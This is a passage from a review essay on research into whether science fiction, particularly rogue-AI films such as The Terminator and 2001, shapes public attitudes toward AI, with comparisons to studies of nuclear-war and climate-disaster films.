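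The two studies measured different things, so they conflict less than they seem to. A fan might enjoy the company of a household robot and still fear one that makes its own decisions. The samples also differed, since Riek and colleagues recruited some of their participants from people who had paid to attend an elaborate cinema event.

Of the surveys, the one by Brewer and colleagues has the strongest design, because they questioned the same people twice. They surveyed 1,936 US adults in March 2020 and 1,205 of them again that September and October. Respondents reported how often they watched science fiction, followed technology news and talked about new technology with family, friends or colleagues. Brewer and colleagues scored each person's support for AI from 0 to 4, based on three questions about developing AI, funding AI research and banning AI.

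Science fiction viewing was not significantly linked to support for AI in March, or to how that support changed by the autumn, after adjustment for age, education, politics, religion, total television viewing and several other characteristics.

When asked what first came to mind about AI, 11% of respondents mentioned science fiction. Thirty-five people named *The Terminator* or Skynet, and ten named HAL or *2001*. Regular viewers of science fiction were more likely to mention it, but no more likely to describe AI as dangerous or out of control. People who mentioned science fiction were also about as supportive of AI as everyone else.

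Science fiction did seem to matter in combination with other habits. Among people who followed technology news nearly every day, the predicted support score was 2.89 for the most frequent science fiction viewers and 2.30 for those who rarely or never watched. Talking about technology had the opposite effect. Among the most frequent viewers, predicted support was 1.77 for those who talked about it nearly every day and 2.65 for those who hardly ever did.

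Brewer and colleagues suggest that news coverage caused the first pattern. Of 114 American news stories from the period, 55% presented AI as a source of progress and 33% as a source of danger, so people who followed the news regularly may have come to see friendly robots as realistic and murderous ones as exaggerated. In conversation, people might talk more about murderous robots because they are more exciting. This explanation is a guess, because the researchers did not record what people said to each other.

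Together, these combinations explained less than one additional percentage point of the variation in later support. The published coefficients also imply that the two influences almost cancel out for a person with average news and conversation habits. Watching science fiction nearly every day would shift that person's support by about 0.04 points on the four-point range.

Brewer and colleagues found no significant evidence that the influence of science fiction depended on respondents' age or other demographic characteristics, so young adults may respond to it much as older adults do.

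More recent evidence is no clearer. In a survey of 601 adults in California in February and March 2025, people who watched more science fiction were more likely to expect AI to harm agriculture, but no more likely to expect it to harm society. Viewing was also unrelated to support for four specific uses of AI on farms and to trust in five kinds of organisation or people that might develop it. The famines common in post-apocalyptic films could explain the agriculture result, but it could also be a fluke, since it was the only clear link among the eleven tested. Studies of other technologies, such as cloning and gene editing, have not found a consistent direction either.

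Duan, Ma'rof and Zaremohzzabieh (2024) reach a much more confident conclusion in *The Influence of Negative Stereotypes in Science Fiction and Fantasy*. They reviewed nine studies published between 2011 and 2023 and concluded that negative portrayals significantly increase fear of AI, especially among younger people. But they looked specifically for research on negative stereotypes, which would tend to miss evidence that science fiction makes people more favourable towards AI. They also summarised the studies in words instead of calculating an average effect, so the review doesn't show how large the increase might be.

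It can be hard to decide which portrayals of AI count as negative. Duan and colleagues list Data, the android officer in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, as a negative stereotype because he lacks emotion, while Brewer and colleagues list him among the helpful and heroic AIs.

### Why fans might like AI more

The simplest explanation is that fans were already interested in technology. Riek and colleagues note that this interest may make it easier for them to imagine a future with robots. A survey could partly test this explanation by measuring people's interest in technology before they start watching science fiction, but it would probably have to begin in childhood.

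Another explanation is that the films themselves make people more favourable, because so many of their machines are likeable. In the study by Riek and colleagues, the three films associated with better attitudes all have sympathetic robots, which fits this explanation. Riek and colleagues compare the effect to contact between social groups, which can reduce prejudice.

Even frightening films can make technology attractive. For *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022), Nader, Toprac and colleagues asked 1,222 people in the United States whether particular titles portrayed AI positively, negatively or both. For *2001*, in which the computer murders most of the crew, 21% chose positive, 19% negative and 46% both. For *Black Mirror*, about 26% chose positive and about 26% negative. Only 35% thought the *Terminator* films portrayed AI negatively.

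Viewers may notice that the machines are clever, powerful and sometimes heroic as well as dangerous. From the second *Terminator* film onwards, a Terminator often protects people. Researchers who class these films as negative and assume that audiences agree will overestimate how much fear they produce.

If prior interest explains the link, showing robot films to a reluctant teenager would not change the teenager's view of AI, but if likeable characters explain it, the choice of film would matter a great deal. Researchers cannot distinguish between these explanations using surveys that ask only how often people watch science fiction.

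### The "killer robot" experiment

In *Does Science Fiction Affect Political Fact?* (2018), the political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter used an experiment to examine whether science fiction affects opinion about a proposed ban on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human making the decision. Campaigners for a ban call these weapons "killer robots", and their opponents accuse them of using ideas from films to frighten the public. Young and Carpenter also summarised the experiment for the politics site Good Authority.

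Young and Carpenter surveyed a representative sample of 1,000 Americans. Respondents said which popular films and series they had seen from a list that included several with killer robots, and gave their views on autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, so they had science fiction fresh in their minds when they answered the questions about weapons, an effect psychologists call priming. The other half answered the film questions afterwards. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" affected people's answers.

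The label had no significant effect. Carpenter had also found in an earlier survey that support for a ban did not depend on whether the question used the name "Campaign to Stop Killer Robots" or a more neutral description. Putting the films first had no significant effect on the sample as a whole either.

Young and Carpenter found an exception only among the most devoted fans, who had seen a lot of science fiction. These fans were more opposed to autonomous weapons than other respondents were, and even more so if they had answered the questions about films first.

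The effect of question order is better evidence of cause than the link between watching science fiction and being more opposed. Respondents chose how much science fiction to watch, so something else about fans could explain why they were more opposed. But the researchers set the order of the questions, so if fans were more opposed when the films came first, thinking about the films probably changed their answers. Fans have more scenes to remember, which would explain why a list of titles affected only them. However, devoted fans are a small part of a sample of 1,000, and results for small groups are more vulnerable to chance.

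When respondents explained their views in their own words, few mentioned science fiction. They gave moral, philosophical and tactical reasons instead. Young and Carpenter conclude that most public opposition comes from legitimate fears about the weapons themselves.

The experiment is good evidence that a scary name and a quick reminder of some films do not alarm most people. It is weaker evidence about the effect of years of viewing, because almost everyone in both halves of the sample would already have known about killer robots from popular culture. Opposing a weapon is also different from fearing an AI takeover. A fan of *WALL-E*, for example, might oppose an army arming robots because they are fond of robots.

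### Does it matter whether viewers find the stories realistic?

The amount of science fiction people watch may matter less than how realistic they think it is. Nader and colleagues tested both factors in a spring 2020 survey, using quotas to match the US population in age, education and gender. They did not report the results on media influence separately for young adults.

Respondents selected everything on a list that they thought AI could do. About 51% said it could replace human jobs, and 19% (228 people) said it could take over the world. They could also choose more than one source for their information about AI. News received 572 mentions and entertainment received 560.

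People who got information about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to think that AI could take over the world. They were more likely to think it could replace jobs or carry out surveillance, but so were people who got information from the news. This is evidence against the idea that learning about AI from films leads people to expect a takeover. But the question did not measure how much people watched, and someone can see dozens of films about rogue AI without considering them a source of information.

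People's beliefs were more closely related to whether they found portrayals of AI realistic. The percentages below come from Nader and colleagues' published counts. They exclude people with no clear view on realism and, in the first two rows, people who were neutral about the belief.

| Belief | Found portrayals realistic | Found them unrealistic | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could have an emotional relationship with an AI | 42% | 15% | 4.0 |
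| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 83% | 64% | 2.8 |
| AI can take over the world | 24% | 19% | 1.3 |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 45% | 59% | 0.6 |
| AI can replace human jobs | 54% | 69% | 0.5 |

Among those who found the portrayals realistic, 108 of 455 (24%) thought AI could take over the world, compared with 33 of 175 (19%) among those who found them unrealistic. Nader and colleagues describe the first group as 1.3 times more likely to believe in a takeover, but the difference is only five percentage points. The 1.3 is an odds ratio, which here is the odds of believing in a takeover in the first group (108/347) divided by the odds in the second (33/142). A value of 1 would mean no difference.

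They report a p-value of .005 for this result, meaning that a relationship at least this strong would appear by chance five times in a thousand if none existed. The four counts give a different figure. A chi-square test, which measures how far the counts are from what one would expect with no relationship, gives about 1.7, for a p-value of about .19. That is well above the usual threshold of .05 for significance, so the difference in belief in a takeover could easily be due to chance.

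Nader and colleagues probably calculated the published p-value from more people than their table of counts shows. The four counts cover only 630 of the 1,222 respondents and 141 of the 228 who thought a takeover possible. Elsewhere, they say they reduced scales of agreement to three categories: agree, neither and disagree. If the remaining 592 people all belong in the "neither" category, the chi-square rises to about 13.9 and the p-value falls to about .001. This doesn't exactly match the published .005 either, but the result would be statistically significant.

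It would also change what the result means. Only about 15% of those 592 people thought AI could take over the world, a lower share than in either of the other groups. The significant difference would then be mainly between people with an opinion about realism and people without one. Perhaps those with no opinion had thought less about AI and ticked fewer boxes. The paper's methods are also unclear because they rule out chi-square tests for questions that allowed several answers, including the one about taking over the world.

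The other differences in the table are large enough to be statistically significant based on the published counts alone. Respondents who found the portrayals realistic were more optimistic about AI and less likely to think it could take jobs or spy on people, so these differences do not suggest that believing in fiction makes people afraid. These respondents may have had gentler stories in mind, since 54% of all respondents thought *Her* was realistic, compared with 35% for the *Terminator* films.

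It is also unclear which belief came first. Someone who already thinks AI could take over the world has reason to call *The Terminator* realistic, whether the idea came from the film, a news story or a computer science lecture. In focus groups that Nader and colleagues held with students and staff at the University of Texas at Austin, only one person thought a *Terminator*-like doomsday was realistic, and that person expected it to look nothing like the film. The participant imagined an AI that was brilliant in one way and stupid in another accidentally destroying the world while trying to optimise some product.

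## Can a single story change how its audience sees AI?

A single story can change what people believe, usually slightly. Most of the evidence comes from studies of university students or older adults, using stories about crime, health and politics. In an experiment closer to the subject, students watched a full-length film about a friendly robot. Afterwards, they had a clearer idea of what such a robot could do, but were not noticeably more willing to use one.

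### How absorption could persuade

The usual explanation for why stories persuade is narrative transportation, or absorption in a story. *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000) took the idea from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared reading to travelling some way from home, losing sight of parts of it and returning a little changed.

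To measure absorption, Green and Brock ask people who have just finished a story to rate 15 statements on a seven-point scale. Eleven statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it", apply to any story. The other four are about how vividly readers pictured particular characters or places. Totals range from 15 to 105, and admitting that one's mind wandered lowers the score. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, report that researchers have since reworded the scale for films and adapted it for children. The scale gives a single score, although absorption varies during a story. When researchers tracked viewers' attention during film excerpts, it was most focused at the suspenseful points.

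Absorption could change beliefs partly because people absorbed in a story argue less with its claims. Someone may question an editorial's claim that AI will escape human control, but while watching *2001* they want to know whether the astronaut will get back into the ship, and disputing the premise would spoil the film. Green and Appel cite a 2020 meta-analysis that pooled the results of earlier studies and found that people resisted stories less than other kinds of message, even when the story was obviously trying to persuade them.

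A story may also change attitudes through vivid imagery. First-hand experience shapes attitudes strongly, and a story that people can picture may work in a similar way. People who have seen *2001* have something like a memory of a spaceship's computer refusing to let a crew member back in, even though nobody has experienced this first-hand. There is less evidence for this route, since few studies have examined its role directly.

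Green and Brock also expected attachment to characters to matter, because people may give more weight to the experiences and opinions of someone they like. In rogue-AI films, that attachment can encourage both distrust of machines and sympathy for them. The detective in *I, Robot*, for example, distrusts robots and is right about most of them, but eventually befriends one. Viewers can also disagree with a character while accepting the story. They may reject the case that VIKI, the film's central computer, makes for taking away human freedom without doubting that a computer could reach that conclusion.

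People are more likely to take general ideas from a story than details that belong to its world. Green and Appel give the example of a political drama that might influence its viewers' politics without convincing them that its president is the real one. Similarly, viewers of *The Terminator* might conclude that an advanced machine would resist being switched off, but they will not think that Skynet runs American defences.

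### Testing the theory with a murder story

In Green and Brock's first experiment, 97 undergraduates read "Murder at the Mall", in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death at a shopping centre. The students then answered questions about violence, psychiatric patients and justice, and completed the transportation scale, which measures how absorbed a reader was in a story. Compared with the less absorbed half, the more absorbed half thought stabbings were more common, by about 0.4 standard deviations, and liked the girl more. They were also somewhat keener to restrict psychiatric patients' freedom, but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

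The story only implied these beliefs, so readers had to generalise from one terrible case. But the experiment could not show that absorption caused the beliefs, because people who already thought shopping centres were dangerous might have found the story more gripping. Green and Brock tested this possibility with another 50 participants, whose beliefs they had recorded five to nine weeks before the reading. Those earlier beliefs did not predict who became absorbed.

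In a later experiment with 258 undergraduates, Green and Brock tried to reduce some readers' absorption by telling them to look out for words that a nine- or ten-year-old would not understand. These readers were less absorbed, and their beliefs matched the story less closely. This is better evidence that absorption affects beliefs, although looking for difficult words may also have distracted them from the story's content. Green and Brock also asked other readers to throw themselves into the story like an actor, but this did not raise absorption above its normal level.

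Knowing that a story is invented seems to do little to reduce its influence. In the first experiment, half the students read the murder as a newspaper report and half as a short story in a literary magazine. The two groups were equally absorbed and reached similar beliefs. About a third of the students could not say correctly afterwards which kind of text they had read, but the results were much the same among those who could.

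Science fiction may influence people's beliefs less than realistic fiction does. *Meaning Through Fiction*, by Appel, Krause and colleagues, cites a 2014 experiment in which readers used information from stories to answer questions about the real world, but did so less when the story was fantastical than when it was about everyday life. If this also applies to films about AI, the time travel in *The Terminator* could make its ideas less persuasive than those in an episode of *Black Mirror* set a few years from now.

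### How big is the effect, and does it last?

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, found an average correlation of 0.17 between encountering a story and holding beliefs that match it, based on 37 results and 7,376 people. For attitudes, the correlation was 0.19. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in people's beliefs. If half of all participants ended up agreeing with the story, about 58% of those who had encountered it would agree, compared with about 42% of those who had not.

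Braddock and Dillard found the same correlation for intentions (0.17) and a slightly higher one for behaviour (0.23), though only five results concerned behaviour. Their findings were mixed on whether it matters that a story is fictional.

These correlations are higher than the 0.107 that Hermann and colleagues found for television viewing in general, but that does not mean one story influences people more than years of television. Participants in experiments usually answer soon after the story, and they are compared with people who have not encountered it at all, whereas even the light viewers in viewing surveys have watched a good deal of television.

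A story's advantage also depends on what it is compared with. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 research reviews and concluded that stories were more persuasive overall, but that the evidence was mixed when stories were compared with statistics. A film could therefore change people's minds about AI without being more persuasive than a clear set of figures.

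In *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time* (2007), Appel and Richter tested whether a story's influence grows over time, a pattern known as a sleeper effect. Standard theories of persuasion predict that the influence will fade quickly, because people absorb a story's claims without thinking hard about them. But readers know that a novel is partly invented, so at first they discount its claims. If they forget where they read a claim before they forget the claim itself, they may come to believe it more over time.

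Appel and Richter gave 81 participants either a story that mixed true and false claims about the real world or an unrelated control story. Some answered questions right after reading, and others answered two weeks later. The false claims had a large effect on the beliefs of readers in the first group and an even larger effect in the second. Readers in the first group were also less certain of their beliefs, while certainty in the second group was back to its usual level.

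Something similar could happen with a rogue-AI film. A viewer might laugh it off at first and remember its central idea months later as something they had heard about AI. But the experiment had only about 20 people in each group, so the effect's growth over time is less certain than the immediate effect. Absorption may not explain the effect. Green and Appel describe later studies in which people picked up false claims more readily from lists than from stories, and absorption made no difference. They suggest that absorption may matter more for lessons people draw from a story's events than for claims stated in it.

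Oschatz and Marker (2020), in *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research*, pooled 14 studies of immediate and delayed effects. According to Green and Appel, stories outperformed other messages over time in changing attitudes, intentions and behaviour, but had no significant long-term advantage in changing beliefs. The finding on beliefs is compatible with a sleeper effect, because Oschatz and Marker compared stories only with non-narrative messages, excluding studies whose control group received no message or an unrelated one. A story and a leaflet could both change beliefs permanently and be equally effective.

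Green and Appel also cite a warning, from a review of prejudice research, that brief, cheap interventions tend to have small, short-lived effects. A series that someone follows for months may therefore have more effect than a single film.

### Absorption and belief in future technologies

A February 2024 survey of 1,015 US adults, whose average age was 46, applied transportation theory to science fiction. Those who watched science fiction at least a few times a month reported how mentally and emotionally immersed they felt while watching. All respondents gave their views on two technologies that do not exist: mind uploading, which would copy a human mind into a computer, and terraforming, which would make other planets habitable.

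More absorbed respondents thought both technologies were more likely to come, after adjustment for age, how often they watched science fiction, how closely they followed science news and several other characteristics. On scales from 0 to 3, each extra point of absorption went with an increase of 0.09 points in the expected likelihood of mind uploading and 0.16 points for terraforming. Following science news was a stronger predictor, with an increase of 0.29 points for each technology. Absorption also predicted support for terraforming but not for mind uploading.

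The way the researchers scored absorption makes this result hard to interpret. They gave a zero to everyone who watched science fiction less than a few times a month, the same score as a regular viewer who felt no immersion. The score therefore partly measures whether someone regularly watches science fiction. If people with no interest in the genre also doubt that anyone will ever upload a mind, absorption will appear to predict belief in mind uploading even if it has no influence on that belief. Adjusting for viewing frequency may not fully remove the problem.

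Comparing regular viewers only with each other would be a fairer test, but enthusiasm for technology could still explain both how absorbed they become and what they expect. The survey is also weak evidence about fear, since people can expect a technology without thinking it dangerous.

### A film about a friendly robot

Appel and colleagues randomly assigned students to watch one of two science fiction films from 2012. In *Robot & Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with a failing memory befriends the robot that looks after him. In the control film, *Safety Not Guaranteed*, three journalists investigate a man who says he has invented a time machine. The researchers excluded students who missed the follow-up survey or already knew of one of the films, which left 56 participants aged 18 to 33, with an average age of 21.

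The two films were equally absorbing, each averaging 5.2 out of 7. Afterwards the students used five-point scales to rate statements about robots that care for elderly people. Those who had seen *Robot & Frank* scored a point higher for having a clear idea of such robots, measured by statements such as "I could name several chores in which service robots could support elderly people". Two weeks later the gap was still 0.97 points.

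Willingness to use a care robot hardly differed between the groups. Students who had seen the robot film scored 0.16 points higher right after the film and 0.12 points higher two weeks later, and both differences could easily be due to chance. The experiment was too small to rule out a real effect, since the first result is compatible with anything from a fall of a third of a point to a rise of two-thirds.

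Appel and colleagues still argue that the film indirectly made students more accepting of robots. The film gave them a clearer idea of care robots, students with a clearer idea felt more personal connection to the robots, and students who felt this connection were more willing to use one. Random assignment supports only the first step. The others are correlations between answers to the same questionnaire, and a student who already liked robots might have scored highly on all three measures. The researchers also suggest that a clearer idea could put some people off, which would offset any gain in acceptance.

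The students judged their own understanding of care robots, and the researchers did not test whether it was accurate, so even a clear idea of the robots could have been wrong. If the robot had turned on Frank, the audience might have left with an equally clear idea of care robots and a much lower opinion of them. Appel and colleagues acknowledge that a story about dangerous technology could have produced more negative results.

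More absorbed viewers did not show a stronger effect, contrary to what transportation theory predicts, but a sample of 56 people is too small to be conclusive.

Much shorter stories may also make robots more appealing. Appel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that two of them ran. People read either a brief story about a robot or a factual leaflet about it, and those who read the story found the robot less eerie.

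### Dystopian fiction and political violence

Better evidence that dark fiction can change opinions comes from stories that aren't about AI. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments with 272 adults and about 700 college-age people. Some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games* or *Divergent*, in which young heroes rebel against oppressive rulers, and then watched scenes from the film version. Other groups saw different material or none.

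Participants then used a slider to rate how justified various actions were against a government that people see as unjust, from 0 (never) to 100 (always). These are the average scores for the two most violent actions.

| Participants | What they saw | Violent protest | Armed rebellion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, median age 31–35 | *The Hunger Games* | 20 | 22 |
| Adults, median age 31–35 | *Divergent* | 18 | 24 |
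| Adults, median age 31–35 | Nothing | 12 | 13 |
| Students, median age 20–21 | *The Hunger Games* | 31 | 31 |
| Students, median age 20–21 | Nothing | 24 | 22 |
| Students, median age 19 | *The Hunger Games* | 30 | 29 |
| Students, median age 19 | News of protests in Thailand | 23 | 23 |
| Students, median age 19 | Nothing | 25 | 24 |

In their summary for Good Authority, Jones and Paris put the effect of dystopian fiction at seven to eight percentage points, but no group on average thought violence was justified more often than not. The fiction did not change opinions about civil disobedience, which most participants already thought justified. Jones and Paris also found no evidence that it made people more apathetic or less trusting of politicians.

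Violent images alone did not have the same effect. In the second experiment, another group watched violent scenes from the *Fast and Furious* films, which have no dystopian politics, and showed no significant increase in support for violence. In the third, one group read and watched real news about protests in Thailand in 2013 and 2014, including footage of tear gas, water cannon and bloody injuries. The news made little difference, and students who had seen *The Hunger Games* scored six or seven points higher than this group.

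The third experiment is weaker evidence than this comparison suggests. Students who saw *The Hunger Games* scored only five points higher than those who saw nothing, a difference that was not statistically significant for either action. The gap between fiction and news was wider because students who saw the news scored slightly lower than those who saw nothing. Jones and Paris also used one-tailed tests, which count a change in only one direction and so make significance easier to reach. The evidence is much stronger when all three experiments are combined, with scores rising six points for violent protest and seven for armed rebellion.

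A common problem with experiments on popular fiction is that many participants already know the story. In their combined results, Jones and Paris found no significant difference in the effect between people who had come across *The Hunger Games* before and those who had not.

In *The Hunger Games*, people oppress other people, and the heroine's rebellion is easy to admire. A rogue-AI film may teach a different lesson, such as that nobody should have built the machine, so researchers cannot predict its effect from these experiments. The experiments do suggest measuring more than fear of AI, because the fiction changed participants' moral judgement about how people may respond to a threat. The amount of fiction may matter too. In Young and Carpenter's "killer robot" experiment, a list of film titles affected only devoted fans, but reading a list is much less absorbing than reading part of a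 novel and watching scenes from the film.

For one part of their research, Jones and Paris held eight focus groups in 2014 with high-school and college students about why dystopian fiction appealed to them. Young adults in the groups spoke of its "really rebellious feel" and said it made them feel that ordinary people could challenge the system.

### Warnings without a plot

Articles and talks can also change opinions about AI in a single sitting, so a film that did the same would not prove that fiction has any special power.

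In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 97 US adults before and after they read excerpts from three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI. One excerpt included a warning that AI might soon rival "the immense power of nuclear weapons". Afterwards, readers thought AI's effect on society was less positive and were less confident that testing could make it safe. The results were inconclusive on whether the excerpts changed readers' views about humans losing control of AI, which was the question closest to a rogue-AI story.

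Hou and colleagues found much stronger evidence of a change in views on AI's effect on society than on safety testing. The Bayes factors, which compare how well the data fit a change with how well they fit no change, were about 147,000 and 37, respectively. The questions about safety testing and loss of control were different before and after the reading, so some of the change in those results may have come from the questions. This part of the study also had no comparison group.

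The researchers used these "doomsday" articles mainly to check that reading could change opinions at all. In the main experiment, another 718 adults read neutral explanations of AI, some of which used human terms, such as saying that AI systems "think" and "make decisions". The wording made little or no difference to readers' opinions. Films make AI characters much more human by giving them voices, faces and motives, which could still affect viewers' opinions.

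For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a talk at Harvard University in March 2026. The talk was based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book co-written by Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes, and then Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, raised questions and counterarguments. Before and after the event, audience members estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly permanent and severe, assuming that companies could develop the technology largely unimpeded.

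Among the 89 people who answered both times, the median estimate rose from 50% to 70%. This overstates the change, because respondents chose between seven broad ranges and the median moved up by one. The mean rose by only six points, from about 51% to 57%, and 54 people did not change their answer. The biggest change was among the 15 people who had previously heard only a little about the argument. Nine of them raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it.

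The survey is a poor guide to what young people would think after such a talk. The 89 respondents had chosen to attend, and only four were undergraduates. Even before the talk, they were more worried than AI researchers, whose median estimate on a similar question in 2023 was 5%. The survey had no comparison group, and some respondents may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker they had just heard. Soares co-wrote both the book and the study, so he also had an interest in the result.

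Neither study compared non-fiction with a film, so they cannot show which is more persuasive. Researchers at the University of Zurich have also run experiments with headlines about AI catastrophe, mainly to test whether such warnings distract people from AI's present harms.

### Making the reader the main character

A story may have more influence when it is about the reader's own life. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents an AI system that helps people write such stories. Participants describe their circumstances, the system writes an opening set in their life, and they continue it while the system suggests the next few words.

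The researchers tested the system in two experiments, neither about AI risk. In the first, with 1,007 US adults, participants imagined waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of cuts to research training. In the second, with 894 adults, they imagined a cyberattack on satellites disrupting their day. One comparison group read an expert-written story on the same subject, and another used the system to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity. The table shows the effect of writing a personal story, in standard deviations.

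| Outcome | Compared with | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| How close the risk felt | Expert-written story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk felt | Unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Support for policies to address it | Expert-written story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Support for policies to address it | Unrelated writing | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.67 |

Personal stories made both risks feel closer by about the same amount, but they affected opinions about satellite security much more than opinions about science funding. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that participants had more settled views on science funding, which had received about 30 times as much news coverage. In the science funding experiment, the stories had a greater effect on people who knew little about the subject, just as newcomers changed their minds most at the Harvard talk. A person's first story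 about AI might therefore have more influence than their tenth, but neither study tested this or included children.

How absorbed participants were in a story seemed to matter less than whether the risk felt relevant to their own lives. The personal stories were no more absorbing than the expert-written ones after accounting for this sense of closeness, which was also more strongly linked to policy opinions than absorption was. These links are correlations, and Ashkinaze and colleagues measured everything immediately after the task. Still, they raise the possibility that a modest story about a chatbot at the viewer's own school could change opinions more than a gripping film about Skynet.

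Some participants thought their stories had gone too far, and one called the satellite attack "a bit too doomsday to be believable". Others became so caught up in their own predicament that they stopped thinking about the policy behind it. Viewers of *The Terminator* could easily do the same, because following Sarah Connor's escape is much easier than asking how the government came to put Skynet in charge of its weapons.

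## What did stories about nuclear war, climate change and biotechnology do to their audiences?

Researchers have studied films about nuclear war and climate change for much longer than films about AI. These films made many viewers more worried, but the worry usually faded within weeks, and viewers did not always understand the danger better afterwards. In surveys about biotechnology, people who follow science fiction tend to see both more benefits and more risks in gene editing. Most participants in this research were adults.

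### A nuclear attack on prime-time television

*The Day After* shows a nuclear attack on the United States and what happens to the survivors. ABC broadcast it on 20 November 1983, during a tense period of the Cold War. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) puts the audience at about 100 million. Psychiatrists and paediatricians had warned that it might harm viewers, and the federal emergency agency put on extra staff.

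*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) surveyed Americans nationwide by telephone on the evening *The Day After* was broadcast, reaching 510 people before the film began and another 418 after it ended. Opinions about a freeze on both sides' nuclear weapons did not change, nor did views of how likely or how terrible a nuclear war would be, although many people had expected the film to turn Americans against the arms race. The only significant shift favoured President Ronald Reagan. The share who refused to say whether Reagan or the Democrat Walter Mondale was more likely to preside over a nuclear war rose from nearly 47% to 58%.

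Interviews on the same evening could have missed a slower change of mind. But *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War* (Fiske, 1986) reviewed more than a dozen reports on the film, with surveys taken from minutes to months after the broadcast, and none had found an effect on nuclear policy preferences. One reason may be that 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze, which left little room for support to grow.

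The film did make viewers more pessimistic about shelters, medical care, food supplies and their own chances of survival in a nuclear war. Young and politically inexperienced viewers were especially likely to say they had learned a lot. People also thought about nuclear war more often for several weeks, whether or not they had watched. Fiske attributes this to the publicity around the film more than to the film itself.

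Publicity for *The Day After* reached almost everyone, so a study that only compared viewers with non-viewers would have missed much of what happened. For *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed the same people two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards. Across the whole sample, people rated their chances of surviving a nuclear war lower, had less desire to survive one and felt less able to help prevent one. Yet they were also more likely to say they would take part in antinuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film. Because of the publicity, the study had no unaffected group for comparison.

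Few people seem to have acted on these intentions. According to Fiske, some contacted antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information, but there was no flood of letters or calls to the White House or Congress.

The immediate fear may have passed within days. For *War of the Worlds Revisited* (1987), Daniel, Wolff and Smith gave a standard anxiety questionnaire to 37 viewers aged 15 to 47, with a median age of 32. The average score rose from 40.90 just before the film to 54.73 just after. Three days later, the 19 viewers still taking part averaged 42.17, slightly below their own starting average of 43.75. The other 18 had dropped out, and the most upset viewers may have been among them.

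Daniel and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier experiment, in which male students watched a film about accidents in a woodworking shop. Those students' anxiety rose by 14 points, compared with 11 for the men who watched *The Day After*. The researchers suggest that a workshop accident may have seemed more realistic than the end of the world.

There is less evidence about children and adolescents. For *Emotional Responses to a Televised Nuclear Holocaust Film*, Cantor, Wilson and Hoffner (1986) telephoned parents of children aged 3 to 18 on the night after the broadcast. The film was not very upsetting overall, but older children were more upset than younger ones. The researchers had predicted this age difference because young children respond mainly to how things look, while older ones also respond to what they mean. If the same is true of AI films, a metal skeleton with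 red eyes might frighten a 5-year-old most, while a 15-year-old might find it more disturbing that nobody can switch Skynet off. However, the survey relied on parents, who do not always know what frightens their children, particularly adolescents.

*The Day After* (1986), by Chavez, Hamilton and Keilin, reports preliminary data from 126 American pupils in grades two to six, roughly ages 7 to 12. Their fears of nuclear war varied with their stage of development and with events around them. Such fears also had sources other than the 1983 film of the same name. In 1978, five years before the film, researchers asked young people in the Boston area what the word "nuclear" brought to mind, and one wrote of "the world's final demise".

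### More worried, but less convinced

In *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), global warming shuts down the Atlantic current that includes the Gulf Stream. Storms then devastate cities around the world and a new ice age begins. Scientists took the possibility of a shutdown seriously, but not the film's timetable.

Anthony Leiserowitz, who studies public opinion on climate change, ran national surveys of Americans a week before the release of the film *The Day After Tomorrow* and four weeks later. The second survey included extra people who had seen the film. *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) concludes that the film considerably affected how its viewers perceived the risk of global warming. In a later account with the same title as the film, Leiserowitz reports that 83% of viewers were concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of non-viewers. Viewers were also more likely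 to expect extreme weather, a Gulf Stream shutdown or a new ice age, and more supportive of climate policies.

These differences remained after adjustment for demographic and political factors, but people who were already worried may have been more likely to see the film. About 10% of the population saw it in cinemas, so even if it caused the whole 11-point gap in concern, it would have raised concern across the country by only about one point. Leiserowitz also ran a survey four months after the release to look for lasting effects, but the later account does not give the results.

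In the British study *Does tomorrow ever come?* (2006), Lowe, Brown and colleagues surveyed 300 filmgoers in Norwich, using a questionnaire designed for people over 12. They questioned the same people before and after the film, so differences between those who chose to watch it and those who did not cannot explain the results. Afterwards, viewers were more concerned about climate change and more motivated to act on it, but they thought it less likely to cause extreme events and had difficulty telling the science from the fiction. German filmgoers reacted similarly, becoming more willing to act even though they thought climate change less probable than before.

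A film can therefore make a danger more worrying and less believable at the same time. Perhaps viewers cared more about the climate after watching New York freeze but decided that nothing so spectacular would happen.

Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004) summarises another British study, in which Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge surveyed some filmgoers before the film and others after it. Those who had seen it wanted to spend more of an imaginary sum on reducing greenhouse gases, but were less likely to understand the science.

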